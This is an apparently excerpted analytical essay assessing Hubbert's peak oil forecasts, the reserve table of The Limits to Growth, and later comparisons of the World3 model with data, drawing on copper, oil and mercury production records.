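Hubbert later revised both forecasts. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that he raised his estimate of total gas to 1,050 trillion cubic feet, with a peak of 18 trillion in 1975. He also raised his estimate for world oil to 2,000 billion barrels, with a peak of about 40 billion a year in about 1995. This time his forecast of the world oil peak was too high, since output was still below 40 billion barrels a year in 2018. Bentley and Boyle explain that he had assumed demand would keep growing freely until the peak, but it fell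 in the 1980s.

Hubbert probably did better on US oil because the country had already used so much of it. By 1956 it had extracted 35% of his lower estimate of the total, and the curve so far left him little choice in how to draw the rest. The world had used only about 7% of its oil and gas, so he had to guess the height of the world peak, and he acknowledged that a different height would change the date. Cavallo (2005) concluded in *Hubbert's model* that the method had worked for the timing of the US peak but had usually failed for the world, for other regions and for gas.

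### Does output follow a bell curve?

Brandt's *Testing Hubbert* is the broadest check of the curve's shape. He collected 139 output curves for US states, groups of states, countries and continents, most of them running to 2004. He used software to fit each one with a bell curve, a pair of straight lines meeting at a peak, and an exponential rise followed by an exponential fall.

None of these shapes was useful in 16 regions, because output had peaks decades apart or moved chaotically. Ohio and Illinois, which Hubbert had used as illustrations in 1956, were among them. Ohio's output passed its 1890s peak in 2019. Of the other 123 regions, the bell fitted best in 59, the straight lines in 26 and the exponential shape in 26, while 12 had no clear best fit. The bell did respectably, though it was the clear best fit in fewer than half of these regions.

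Brandt then allowed each shape to rise and fall at different rates. Only 74 regions had enough data after their peak for this comparison, and the table shows how many of them each shape fitted best. His scoring penalised the lopsided shapes for having one more number to adjust, so they did not win merely because of it.

| Shape | Same rate up and down | Different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 5 | 14 |
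| Straight lines | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential | 7 | 25 |

No curve was clearly the best fit in seven regions. The symmetrical bell that Hubbert's followers normally use fit best in only five of the 74. Output rose by a median of 7.8% a year and fell by a median of 2.6%, and the rise was faster than the fall in 67 regions. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a sudden collapse in supply. But Brandt judged by eye that 40 to 50 of the regions had a sharper peak than the bell, which would leave less time to adjust when growth turned into decline.

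The UK Energy Research Centre's assessment also cast doubt on the midpoint rule. In 55 countries past their peak, output began to fall, on average, after about a quarter, rather than half, of the recoverable oil had been extracted.

Supporters of the bell curve have argued that it should fit large regions best, because the irregularities of many small producers cancel out. The French geologist Jean Laherrère compared the 20,000 producers in the United States to random events, whose sum tends towards a bell shape. Brandt objected that the producers are not independent, since they all respond to the same oil price and often to the same regulations. His data supported the objection, because after he adjusted for scale, the bell curve fitted regions with a large area or output hardly any better than small ones.

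Brandt's 139 curves overlap, so Wyoming's oil counts once for the state and again for the West, the United States, the Americas and the world. He also tested only how well each shape fitted past production. He thought a symmetrical curve might still be more useful for forecasting, because nobody can measure the rate of decline before the decline begins.

### How estimates of the total drift upwards

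Nehring (2006) tested forecasts in *Hubbert's Unreliability*, a three-part article for the Oil & Gas Journal. He chose two large, thoroughly explored American oil regions, the San Joaquin Valley in California and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. For each region, he applied the method Hubbert had developed by the mid-1960s to the data that existed in 1964, 1982 and 2000. In that version, the analyst derives U from a plot of cumulative discoveries instead of relying on a geologist's estimate. The curve flattens as explorers find less, and U is the level it approaches. Nehring then projected output and compared his projections with actual production.

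The table gives his results in billion barrels.

| Region | U from 1964 data | U from 1982 data | U from 2000 data | Output in 2000 forecast from 1964 data | Actual output in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin Valley | 8 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 0.016 | 0.218 |
| Permian Basin | 19 | 28.5 | 35.75 | 0.059 | 0.333 |

The estimate of U roughly doubled in 36 years, even though the discovery curve had almost levelled off in each year and an analyst would have had good reason to feel confident. Hubbert knew that companies report new fields too cautiously, and had worked out correction factors. These raise the 1964 estimates to 9.5 and 27.5 billion barrels, which are closer but still too low.

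New fields explain little of the increase. Nehring found that 83% of it in the Permian Basin, and 98% in the San Joaquin Valley, came from fields discovered by 1950. In the San Joaquin Valley, companies heated the thick oil so that it would flow. In the Permian Basin, they drilled wells closer together and improved their methods of pushing oil towards the wells. Adelman described the same growth at Kern River, a San Joaquin field. Hubbert's corrections covered recent discoveries, so they missed nearly all of this growth.

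Both regions also peaked later than forecast. For the Permian Basin, Nehring calculated that the corrected 1964 data implied a peak of 583 million barrels in 1970, but output rose to 746 million in 1974. The uncorrected data implied that the peak had already passed. None of the six forecasts made before an actual peak predicted that peak correctly, and five of them put it in the past.

Two regions are a small sample, and new recovery methods worked especially well in both. Nehring also had a stake in the question, although it might have biased him in Hubbert's favor. He had used Hubbert's methods in the 1970s and 1980s, and Hubbert had used Nehring's estimate of the world's oil in 1977. Nehring's own projections had so consistently turned out too low that he declined to supply copies.

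Sorrell and Speirs reached a more general version of the same conclusion. They applied several curve-fitting techniques to data from a number of oil regions to see whether the techniques agreed on U. They concluded that curve fitting works in fewer situations than its supporters claim, and with wider margins of error than most of its users assume.

### Was the forecast only about the methods of 1956?

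Hubbert's defenders reply that critics judge him by a forecast he did not make. The 1956 paper defines its totals as oil that producers could extract "by methods now in use". Bentley and Boyle add that he later said explicitly that his studies covered conventional oil and excluded oil shale and the heavy oil of Venezuela's Orinoco region. On this reading, horizontal drilling in shale has no bearing on whether he was right.

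When Hubbert made his forecasts, companies were recovering only about a third of the oil in their fields. He expected that share to rise, but too slowly to change the date of a peak expected within 10 or 15 years. He thought improved recovery would make the decline after the peak less steep. He was right on both points, at least until 2008. Nehring conceded that without the oil from newer recovery methods, forecasts from 1964 would have been fairly accurate for both of the regions he studied.

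Nehring nevertheless called the defence a tactic of desperation, because it "only saves the method by destroying its relevance". Drivers and refineries need oil, however it is extracted. The defence also makes the forecast hard to check, since official statistics do not separate out the barrels that companies could have extracted with 1956 equipment. If the forecast assumed that extraction methods would stay the same, later production can neither confirm nor refute it, because those methods changed.

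In Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, a reader named Duncan defended Hubbert's original combination of a geological estimate and a hand-drawn curve, but agreed with Cavallo that the bell curve was unsatisfactory for forecasting and useful mainly for teaching. *World peak oil production still years away*, also in Oil & Gas Journal, says that arguments that the decline must mirror the rise depend on a constant oil price, and that US gas output did not decline in that way.

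The defense that Hubbert assumed the production methods of 1956 is weakest for his other two forecasts, of world oil and US gas. World oil output was 74% above his forecast peak by 1977, and US gas output was more than 50% above his forecast peak by the early 1970s, long before companies produced much oil or gas from shale. Most of that oil and gas came from ordinary reservoirs, which his estimates of total recoverable oil and gas were supposed to cover.

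## The reserve table in The Limits to Growth, 1972

*The Limits to Growth*, written by a team at MIT, started from reserves alone, whereas Hubbert had started from an estimate of all the oil that would ever be extracted. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, explains how quickly steady percentage growth adds up. The second chapter applies this to food, minerals and pollution, and includes a table of 19 fuels and metals that people have argued about ever since.

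The Limits to Growth took its reserve figures and growth rates from the US Bureau of Mines. For each material, it gives the static index, the exponential index, and the exponential index if reserves were five times as large. Eight of the 19 rows appear below. The years in brackets, which are not in the book, were calculated by adding each index to 1970.

| Material | Growth in use per year | Static index | Exponential index | Index at five times reserves |
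|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 (1979) | 29 (1999) |
| Mercury | 2.6% | 13 | 13 (1983) | 41 (2011) |
| Silver | 2.7% | 16 | 13 (1983) | 42 (2012) |
| Tin | 1.1% | 17 | 15 (1985) | 61 (2031) |
| Zinc | 2.9% | 23 | 18 (1988) | 50 (2020) |
| Lead | 2.0% | 26 | 21 (1991) | 64 (2034) |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 (1990) | 50 (2020) |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 (1991) | 48 (2018) |

The mercury row contains a small mistake. It lists 13 years for both indices, but the second assumes growing use and should be 11 years by the book's formula.

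### What the team claimed

Critics often accuse the book of predicting that the world would run out of gold by about 1980 and oil by about 1990 or 2000. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* says the team calculated that known reserves of copper would run out in 36 years, lead in 26 and mercury in 13, even if consumption did not grow. This describes the static index accurately, as long as the reader notices the word "known". A *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* was less careful. It accused the Club of Rome of claiming that only 550 billion barrels of oil remained. The table lists 455 billion barrels as known reserves, and the team also calculated how long 2,275 billion would last.

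One defender of The Limits to Growth replies that in 2000 oil companies had declared reserves equal to about 40 years of consumption, and nobody accused them of predicting the end of oil in 2040. This is a good defence of the static index, but the text around the table is harder to defend. The MIT team wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth" and described the exponential index as the probable lifetime of a resource if growth continued. Readers had some excuse for taking these sentences as forecasts.

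The Limits to Growth then qualified the indices with a computer model of a single mineral with a static index of 400 years, much like chromium. In the model, the price stays low for decades because better technology lets miners use poorer ore. Technology eventually can't keep up with demand, and the price rises, slowly at first and then very fast. Users economise and switch to other metals. After 125 years about 5% of the mineral is left, but it costs too much to mine. Doubling the 1970 reserves extends use by only 20 years, to 145.

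The Limits to Growth, like Jevons and the Paley Commission, predicted that minerals would become too expensive before they ran out. Its main claim was a conditional forecast that most important minerals would be extremely costly by 2072.

The book's discussion of minerals opens with a long quotation from another work, which includes something closer to a dated forecast. According to the quotation, silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century, even at higher prices. This was wrong about tin. Mines produced 20% more of it in 2000 than in 1970, and its real price had fallen by half.

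### What mines and wells have produced since

Fifteen of the 19 materials have now passed the date that the exponential index implied for them, and none has run out. The next table shows how much of four of these materials producers have extracted. The last column gives the minimum that companies must have added to reserves since 1970. The copper figure includes the reserves that remain today, but the other three figures assume that nothing is left in the ground, so they understate the true additions.

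| Material | Reserves in 1970 | Extracted since | When extraction passed the 1970 reserves | Added to reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 280 million tonnes | 712 million tonnes | 2002 | 1,412 million tonnes |
| Petroleum | 455 billion barrels | about 1,300 billion barrels | early 1990s | at least 845 billion barrels |
| Tin | 4.4 million tonnes | 9.5 million tonnes by 2011 | 1990 | at least 5.1 million tonnes |
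| Mercury | 115,000 tonnes | 184,000 tonnes by 2011 | 1986 | at least 69,000 tonnes |

The petroleum figure is a rough estimate. World output was 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and about 30 billion in 2024, and an average of 25 billion over those 48 years gives 1,200 billion. Output in 1970 was about 15 billion, going by the 1972 table, so the years from 1971 to 1976 add roughly another 100 billion. Leaving out present reserves is probably sensible for oil, given Adelman's doubts about the generous estimates of the Gulf states. But the static index for oil was 31 years in the 1972 table, and the head of BP cited more than 40 in 2008. It would have shrunk if nobody had added to reserves.

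The exponential index predicted fairly well when producers would have mined as much as their 1970 reserves. Mercury mines passed that point three years later than predicted, tin mines five years later, and copper mines 11 years later. The reserve figures were also sound, since the book's 308 million short tons of copper equal the 280 million tonnes that the USGS still gives for 1970. But mining did not have to stop once producers had used up that amount.

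### Where the additional copper came from

*Long Term Availability of Copper*, from the intergovernmental International Copper Study Group, uses USGS figures to show that the world has had an average of 38 years of copper reserves since 1960. That average includes a long decline. In a series from the International Copper Association (2018), an industry body, reserves equalled 47 years of mine output in 1970 and 61 years in 1975, but only 26 years in 2000. The ratio recovered to 40 years by 2010 and is about 43 years now. *The Limits to Growth* gives 36 years for 1970, probably because the team divided reserves by consumption, which can include recycled copper.

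Most of the additions are fairly recent. Companies added about 300 million tonnes between 1970 and 1999, slightly more than they mined, and roughly 1,100 million tonnes between 1999 and 2024.

Some of this copper came from exploration, both for new deposits and around existing mines, where more drilling often reveals more ore. Geologists have also raised their estimate of the total resource, which was 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the latest USGS summary for the metal, reports an assessment that 5 billion tonnes remained in the ground as of 2015, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits. Miners had already extracted another 600 million tonnes.

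Companies also lowered the cut-off grade, which is the smallest share of metal that makes rock worth processing. Suppose it costs $30 to mine and process a tonne of rock, and copper sells for $6,000 a tonne. The company breaks even on rock that is 0.5% copper. If the cost falls to $24, it breaks even at 0.4%, and all the rock between those two grades can count as reserves without any new discovery. A rise in the copper price to $7,500 has the same effect.

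A reserve table doesn't show whether reserves grew because mining became cheaper or because the price rose. Cheaper mining makes copper more plentiful in the sense that matters to buyers, whereas a higher price adds to reserves because buyers are paying more. The real price of copper in the United States more than tripled between 2003 and 2007, so higher prices probably caused at least part of the growth in reserves after 1999.

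New processing methods opened up other kinds of ore. Companies produce most copper by concentrating and smelting low-grade ores in which the metal is combined with sulphur. According to USGS's *Copper Statistics and Information*, a growing share now comes from leaching oxidised ores with acid. Miners trickle dilute acid through heaps of broken rock, collect the liquid and recover the copper from it with an electric current. This avoids smelting and can make it worthwhile to process rock that a mine would once have dumped as waste.

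A final part of the increase comes from how reserves are defined. Flanagan counts 100 million tonnes of reserves in Australia, but only 27 million meet the code that Australian mining companies must follow when they report to investors. The larger figure also includes deposits that geologists have measured fairly well but companies have not yet shown to be worth mining. Using the stricter figure would reduce the world total from 980 to 907 million tonnes. Other countries have their own definitions, and Russia has several. The USGS does not measure reserves itself, and it sometimes repeats an old national figure for years because nobody has published a new one.

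Neither the USGS nor the ICSG says how much of the 1,412 million tonnes came from each cause. Australia's definition accounts for about 5%. Even if other countries' definitions inflated the total by several times that amount, companies would still have added far more copper to their reserves than they held in 1970.

### How the five-times column has held up

The MIT team calculated the last column to show that even very large discoveries would not delay exhaustion by much. Eight of its dates have passed, but producers are still extracting all eight resources: gold (1999), mercury (2011), silver (2012), copper (2018), natural gas (2019), petroleum and zinc (both 2020), and aluminium (2025).

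Each date depends on a stock and a growth rate, and for copper both were wrong. Past output plus present reserves comes to six times the reserves of 1970, rather than the five times assumed. The growth rate was the bigger error. The team projected that use would grow by 4.6% a year, which would have raised mine output to more than 70 million tonnes by 2025. Actual output was 23 million, after average growth of about 2.5% a year.

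Correcting the two errors one at a time separates their effects. If reserves had grown exactly fivefold and output had followed its actual path, about 690 million tonnes would be left today, enough to last until about 2047 at recent growth rates. If instead output had grown by 4.6% a year from its 1970 level, miners would use up the whole sixfold stock by about 2028. The second date is unrealistic, because companies would have looked for more copper if they had been selling three times as much. Still, it shows that the slowdown in demand did more than the additional copper to keep the world supplied.

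Oil is similar. At the projected growth of 3.9% a year, the world would have used about 103 billion barrels in 2020, more than three times what it now produces. Because it used much less, it has extracted only a little over half of the 2,275 billion barrels *The Limits to Growth* allowed for.

Silver consumption, by contrast, grew by about 2.2% a year, not far below the projected 2.7%. USGS's *Silver* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 35,700 tonnes, compared with about 10,700 tonnes implied by the 1972 table. If the growth was fairly even, people have used more than five times the silver reserves of 1970, although some of that silver was recycled. Slower demand can't explain why silver lasted so far past its projected exhaustion date, so the supply must have been larger than the team allowed for.

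The team said its claim about 2072 would hold under any assumptions about discoveries, technology, substitution or recycling, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. For copper, this conditional claim still looks reasonable. A century of growth at 4.6% from the 1970 level would require about 12.6 billion tonnes, more than twice the 5.6 billion in the USGS assessment, which includes copper already mined. But copper demand did not keep growing at that rate, and neither did demand for oil.

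The reference to substitution is also odd. When buyers switch to another material, demand for the first stops growing exponentially, so the condition no longer holds. The team's assumption of exponential growth ruled out one of the main ways a shortage might end. By the criteria used for the earlier forecasts, the table did well on known quantities and badly on dates, if it counts as a forecast at all. It is too early to judge the hundred-year claim, but its condition has already failed for several of the materials.

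### Mercury

*The Limits to Growth* cited a 500% rise in the price of mercury over 20 years as evidence that scarcity had begun. But the real price had peaked in 1965, according to USGS's *Mercury Statistics* (2012). It had fallen by 60% by 1971, the year before the book came out, and by 88% by 1976.

World mine output of mercury peaked at 10,400 tonnes in 1971. It fell to 1,360 tonnes in 2000 and to about 210 tonnes in 2025, according to *Mercury* (Sheaffer, 2026). The 2025 figure excludes the United States and may miss some small producers, but the decline is not in doubt. From output alone, this would look like a clear case of a mineral running out, with a peak within a year or two of the forecast and a steep decline afterwards.

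Mercury output fell because buyers were giving up the metal, which is poisonous. A shortage of ore should have raised the price if demand had held up, but the real price in 2000 was 88% lower than in 1971. In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency listed mercury as a hazardous air pollutant, and manufacturers later removed it from most batteries and paints. Digital thermometers replaced mercury ones, and chlorine plants switched from mercury electrodes to other kinds of cell. American consumption fell from about 2,700 tonnes in 1969 to an estimated 200 tonnes in 2000.

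The price of mercury later rose again, and by 2011 it was about nine times its 2000 level in real terms. Spain's centuries-old Almadén mine had stopped mining in 2003, and Europe and the United States were restricting exports. Government policy contributed more to the increase than geology did, though a forecaster could easily have mistaken it for a sign of depletion.

Sheaffer estimates that the world still has 600,000 tonnes of mercury resources, enough for centuries at the present rate of use. The MIT team calculated that five times the 1970 reserves, slightly less than Sheaffer's figure, would be gone by 2011. In November 2024 the US Department of Energy hired a company in Texas to build a long-term storage facility for up to 7,000 tonnes of the country's unwanted mercury.

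## The World3 model and fifty years of comparisons with data

The reserve table in *The Limits to Growth* considered each material separately. The book's main warning, that growth would end in a collapse within a century unless people changed course, came from a computer model called World3. In the model, resources, population, industry, farming and pollution affect one another. Several researchers have since compared World3 with what happened, and most report a good match. But a match up to the present is evidence of a coming collapse only if it tests the part of the model that produces the collapse.

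### Five linked quantities

World3 tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It starts with values for 1900 and uses about a hundred causal links to calculate how each changes until 2100.

*The Nature of Exponential Growth* attributes the system's growth to two feedback loops. People have children, who later have children of their own, and factories produce goods, including the machinery for more factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery offset some of this growth, but in the 1960s industrial output still rose by 7% a year and population by 2%. The other three quantities limit growth because people need food, industry uses up resources, and farms and factories release pollution that can shorten lives and damage crops.

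World3 is deliberately coarse. It has a single world population, with no countries and no trade. A single pollutant stands for long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and pesticides, and a single resource stands for every fuel and mineral. The MIT team wanted to know only whether growth would level off, oscillate, or overshoot its limits and collapse. The team left the vertical scales off its graphs to discourage people from reading exact values.

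### How a shrinking stock stops growth

In the standard run, where past behaviour continues unchanged, the world has used about 5% of its 1900 stock of the single resource by 1970, and the rest would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The team considered 250 years generous because most materials in its reserve table had a much shorter static index.

Yearly resource use equals population times use per person, which rises with wealth. In 1970 the world produced about $230 of industrial output per person. The American figure was about $1,600, and Americans used roughly seven times as much of the resource as the average person. The team assumed that other countries would follow the same path, with use rising steeply and then levelling off, as American use of steel and copper had. If the 7 billion people it expected by 2000 had all lived like Americans of 1970, they would have used nearly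 14 times as much as the world did in 1970. A supply that would last 250 years at the world's 1970 rate of use would then have lasted about 18 years.

Mining takes a growing share of industrial capital as the best deposits go. According to Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, the share stays at 5% until nearly half of the stock has gone, which allows for better technology, and then climbs steeply, to 60% when a quarter is left. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, adds that it reaches 50% when 30% is left. In simplified form, industrial output is

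Q = K(1 − f)/v

where K is industrial capital, f is the share of it in mining and drilling, and v is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, which is constant.

Suppose that 7% of capital wears out each year and that investment equals 11% of capital when f is 5%. Capital then grows by 4% a year. If people keep investing the same share of output, investment falls as f rises. The first two columns of the table come from World3, and the last two from this example.

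| Stock left | Share of capital in mining | Output from the same total capital | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5% | 100 | +4% |
| 30% | 50% | 53 | −1.2% |
| 25% | 60% | 42 | −2.4% |

Growth stops when mining takes about 40% of capital. After that, investment no longer replaces the machinery that wears out.

If resource use grows by 4% a year, a rate the team used in testing this part of the model, half of the original stock is left in about 2014, and only 30% is left less than eight years later. Over that period, the share of capital in mining rises from around 5% to 50%.

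These dates fit the standard run. In Turner's account of it, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015. Farms get less fertiliser and machinery, health services deteriorate, and the death rate rises from about 2020. Population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, but falls by half a billion per decade from about 2030. Average living standards end up close to those of the early 20th century.

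Doubling the 1970 stock delays the halfway point by only about 15 years, to about 2029, if use still grows by 4% a year. In the team's run with a doubled stock, pollution stops growth first. Factories and farms expand for longer, pollution overwhelms the natural processes that absorb it, and the death rate jumps. This switch from scarcity to pollution depends on a curve relating pollution to health worldwide, which nobody had measured. With very little data, the team guessed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would do almost no harm and that 100 times would do a great deal. In the version of the standard run that the team documented in 1974, industry declines early enough for pollution to peak at about 11 times the 1970 level.

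### The objections of the 1970s

World3 has no prices, which economists considered a fatal flaw. Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen argued that when a material became scarce, its price would rise and buyers would switch to something else. Turner replies that World3 doesn't need prices because the team fitted the model's links to how economies had responded to scarcity and abundance. But the team fitted them to the years 1900 to 1970, when, by its own estimate, the world used only 5% of its resources. Those years provide little evidence of how people would respond once more than half were gone.

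Solow had expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. Herrington (2021) points out in *Update to Limits to Growth* that governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. This is fair criticism of Solow's prediction about taxes, but it doesn't address market prices, which probably helped to increase copper reserves in the 2000s without any tax.

World3 pools its resources into a single stock in which any mineral can replace any other at no cost, so the economy never stops for lack of one metal. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil thought this made no sense, since oil has many substitutes and phosphate rock has none. However, the model doesn't let anything outside the stock, such as sunlight or wind, replace what is in it. Turner accepts that a switch to renewable energy would be roughly the same as giving the model an unlimited stock, although he doubts that renewables could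 deliver energy fast enough for a modern economy. He adds that with an unlimited stock, growth in World3 runs into other limits.

A group at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the MIT team underestimated invention. In a model of exponential growth, a steady improvement has far more effect than a single one. Doubling the stock delays the halfway point by about 15 years. If people learned each year to produce the same output with about 2% less of the resource, use would grow by 2% a year rather than 4%, and the halfway point would come in about 2031 without any new discoveries. It would come in about 2048 if use grew by 1% a year, and in about 2088 if use did not grow.

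The team's defenders reply that it did test technology. In its "comprehensive technology" run, the resource stock is practically unlimited, industry recycles 75% of its materials and releases a quarter as much pollution per unit of output, and farms double their yields. A collapse still comes late in the 21st century. But the gains from technology happen only once. Two doublings of output, which take 35 years at 4% growth, cancel out the cut in pollution.

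The team later modelled technological progress as continuous. In the 2004 version of this run, technology improves by 4% a year, and Herrington reports that the rising cost of technology causes a moderate decline but not a collapse. She considers that rate of progress exceptionally fast by past standards. On this evidence, the Sussex group was right that steady progress changes the result, and the remaining disagreement is about how fast technology can improve and for how long.

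William Nordhaus, another economist, described this kind of modelling in 1973 as measurement without data. He was writing about an earlier world model by Jay Forrester, whose methods the MIT team had adopted. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, later admitted that some of the numbers in World3 were pure guesses. The team defended the model by arguing that the structure of the loops matters more than the numbers, so large errors may change the date of a collapse but not whether one happens.

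Critics tested World3 by changing three industrial parameters by 10% from 1970 onwards, which altered the results considerably and, they thought, avoided the collapse. Turner repeated the test and found that the changes only delayed it. Output per person stayed level for decades and then fell. His result supports the World3 team on the general pattern, but it also means small errors in the parameters can move the date of collapse by decades.

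### The comparisons with data

Turner's first comparison covers 1970 to 2000, and his second extends it to 2010. Both use the scenarios from the 1970s. Herrington used the 2004 version of the model and data up to about 2019. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the 2004 version to fit the previous 50 years of data more closely.

Governments count people, births and deaths directly, but no official statistic measures the other quantities in World3. Each researcher had to choose stand-ins for them.

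| Quantity in World3 | Turner | Herrington | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | The same index; investment in buildings and equipment | Index of industrial production |
| Food | Calories | Calories | Calories |
| Services | Electricity use; literacy | Education index; health and education spending | Education index |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon dioxide in the air; discarded plastic | Carbon dioxide in the air |
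| Resources | Fuels left in the ground | Fossil fuels left; 21 metals left | Fossil fuel use |

Both Herrington and Nebel's team also included two measures added in the 2004 version: human welfare and the ecological footprint, which estimates how much land people's consumption requires.

All of them measured the fit with the normalised root mean square deviation:

D = √(Σ(m − d)²/N) ÷ (Σd/N)

Here m is the model's value on a given date, d is the observed value and N is the number of dates. A result of 0.2 means the typical gap is 20% of the average observed value. Turner and Herrington both treated about 20% as the limit of a good fit.

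In Turner's first comparison, the standard run was within 20% of the observed data on every measure except the death rate. He also tested "comprehensive technology" and "stabilized world", a run in which people deliberately limit population and industrial growth. Both projected far more food and services than the world actually had. The standard run also fit best in his second comparison, although his industrial data stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. He still suggested that the crisis might be an early sign of the collapse projected in that run.

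Herrington reached a different result. She compared data on ten variables with Turner's three scenarios and the doubled-stock run, and counted how often each scenario was closest, allowing ties. "Comprehensive technology" was closest seven times, the doubled-stock run six times, the standard run four times and "stabilized world" three times. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. Growth halts by about 2030 in both best-fitting scenarios, but only the doubled-stock run ends in collapse.

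Nebel and colleagues started from the doubled-stock run and selected 35 of the model's parameters. Their program changed one parameter at a time, kept whichever value reduced the average deviation, and repeated this until further changes made little difference. In the average, population counted twice as much as each of industrial output, pollution, resources and services. The table gives some of their results, and lower numbers are better.

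| Measure | Recalibrated run | Standard run | Doubled-stock run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Food | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Pollution | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Resources | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Human welfare | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Some of these deviations look much worse than Turner's, mainly because the team compared yearly growth rates for industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services. A model can be roughly right about the level of industrial output and still be wrong about its growth rate in most years.

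The recalibrated run fits the data 18% better overall than the standard run, but it is worse on food, resources and human welfare. Industrial output peaks higher and slightly sooner than in the standard run. A shortage of resources then causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run, too late to cause the collapse.

### What a good fit can show

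The part of World3 that produces the collapse had hardly begun to operate before about 2010. While mining takes only 5% of capital, the modelled economy grows much as it would with unlimited minerals. Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of the model would have spread to the others and spoiled the match with the data. This is reasonable for births, investment and food, which affect the results from the start. But the steep part of the capital curve, where mining's share rises quickly, could be completely wrong without spoiling the match up to 2010, because the model had not yet reached it.

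Turner also tried to check the curve directly. Oil producers obtain 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they use for extraction, so extraction takes 5% to 10% of the energy they obtain. If machinery uses energy at a similar rate throughout the economy, extraction also takes 5% to 10% of the capital. World3 has a similar share when about half of the resource stock is left, and Turner thought that roughly half of conventional oil was left.

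That check also confirms only the flat part of the curve. The collapse depends on the later jump to 50% and beyond. The MIT team based that jump on evidence such as the cost of finding oil in the United States. Adelman's finding that the worldwide cost of developing oil reserves had stayed stable is evidence against it.

Turner tested a more optimistic curve, in which better methods of extracting tight oil and similar fuels keep the share of capital needed for extraction low until only about 10% of the stock is left. The collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. So in World3, even much cheaper extraction doesn't prevent collapse as long as the stock is finite, use keeps growing and nothing can replace it.

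The measure of fit is also easy to satisfy for anything that grows smoothly. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 had extrapolated output at 3% a year, assuming no limits, and it actually grew by 2.5%. The deviation over 30 years would be about 12%, within the 20% threshold. A good fit therefore doesn't show that limits exist.

The scenarios also differ little until recently. Herrington notes that the doubled-stock and "comprehensive technology" runs barely separate before 2020, although only one collapses. She also warns that another year's data could change which scenario is closest for some variables. In the 2023 study, the totals for the standard and doubled-stock runs differ by only 0.016.

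Nobody can observe the original stock of resources, the quantity that matters most. Turner assumed that metals were unlimited and used two estimates of the world's energy fuels, 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. On the low estimate, 76% was left in 2000, somewhat more than in the standard run. On the high estimate, 91% was left, which matched "comprehensive technology" very well. In Herrington's comparison, the standard and doubled-stock runs have the same curve for the share of resources left, so Herrington could not use this variable to distinguish between them.

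The recalibration to fifty years of data also could not determine whether the standard run's 1972 figure for the resource stock was too high or too low. When Nebel and colleagues began their search at twice that figure, the search ended 30% above it. When they began at the figure itself, the search ended slightly below it.

The results also depend on which data stand in for the model's variables. Electricity use per person grew about as fast as services in the standard run, but literacy grew much more slowly, and by 2000 the two measures were about 20% apart. For pollution, the standard run was 20% too low by one of Herrington's stand-ins and 59% too high by the other.

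A scenario can fit the data well even when its assumptions are false. The 2004 version of "comprehensive technology", the scenario that was closest most often, put pollution emissions in 2020 at 10% below their 2000 level, but global carbon dioxide emissions rose. Similarly, some of the recalibrated run's improved fit comes from impossible or implausible values. Its labour force is slightly larger than the entire working-age population. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry falls from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116.

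### The downturn that was due by 2025

In 2014 Quiggin described Turner's date of 2015 as "a pretty big call", a comment he reposted a year later in *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin 2015). World industrial output did not collapse in 2015 or soon afterwards. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues found that its growth had slowed but saw no turning point. They pointed to a fall in the human development index from 2019, a fall in the education index in 2021, and a rise in the death rate in 2020, the first since 1964. The Covid-19 pandemic is a more obvious explanation for these changes than a shortage of minerals, and the researchers acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce events like the pandemic.

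In their recalibrated run, industrial output was at its peak when they wrote and about to fall steeply. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) entered their parameters into the same program and got the same curve, with output collapsing by 2025 at the latest. He then compared the curve with world production of motor vehicles and concluded that the slump had not happened. Warm thinks the world is close to its limits, so he had no obvious motive to overlook a slump.

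Other figures support him. World crude oil output in August 2025 almost matched its November 2018 record. China, which burns about half of the world's coal, mined roughly 1.7% more in 2025 than in 2024. Vehicle production peaked in 2017 and again in 2025.

These industries are only part of the economy, and they were not booming. Because population has grown, a return to the oil and vehicle output of 2017 or 2018 means less output per person than in those years. German industrial production has been falling slowly since about 2018. This looks like stagnation in some places and industries rather than a worldwide collapse, which would hardly have left oil, coal and vehicle output so high.

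Warm thinks the pandemic distorted the data behind the 2023 study and made the stock look too small. He changed only that number, raising it by 19% to fit motor vehicle production, and found that industrial output should peak at about the time he was writing. He published the calculation in a newsletter guest post, without peer review, and it uses one industry to represent all the others. He concedes that vehicle production so far fits any of the three stocks he tried, and expects the figures for 2026 to 2028 to show which is closest.

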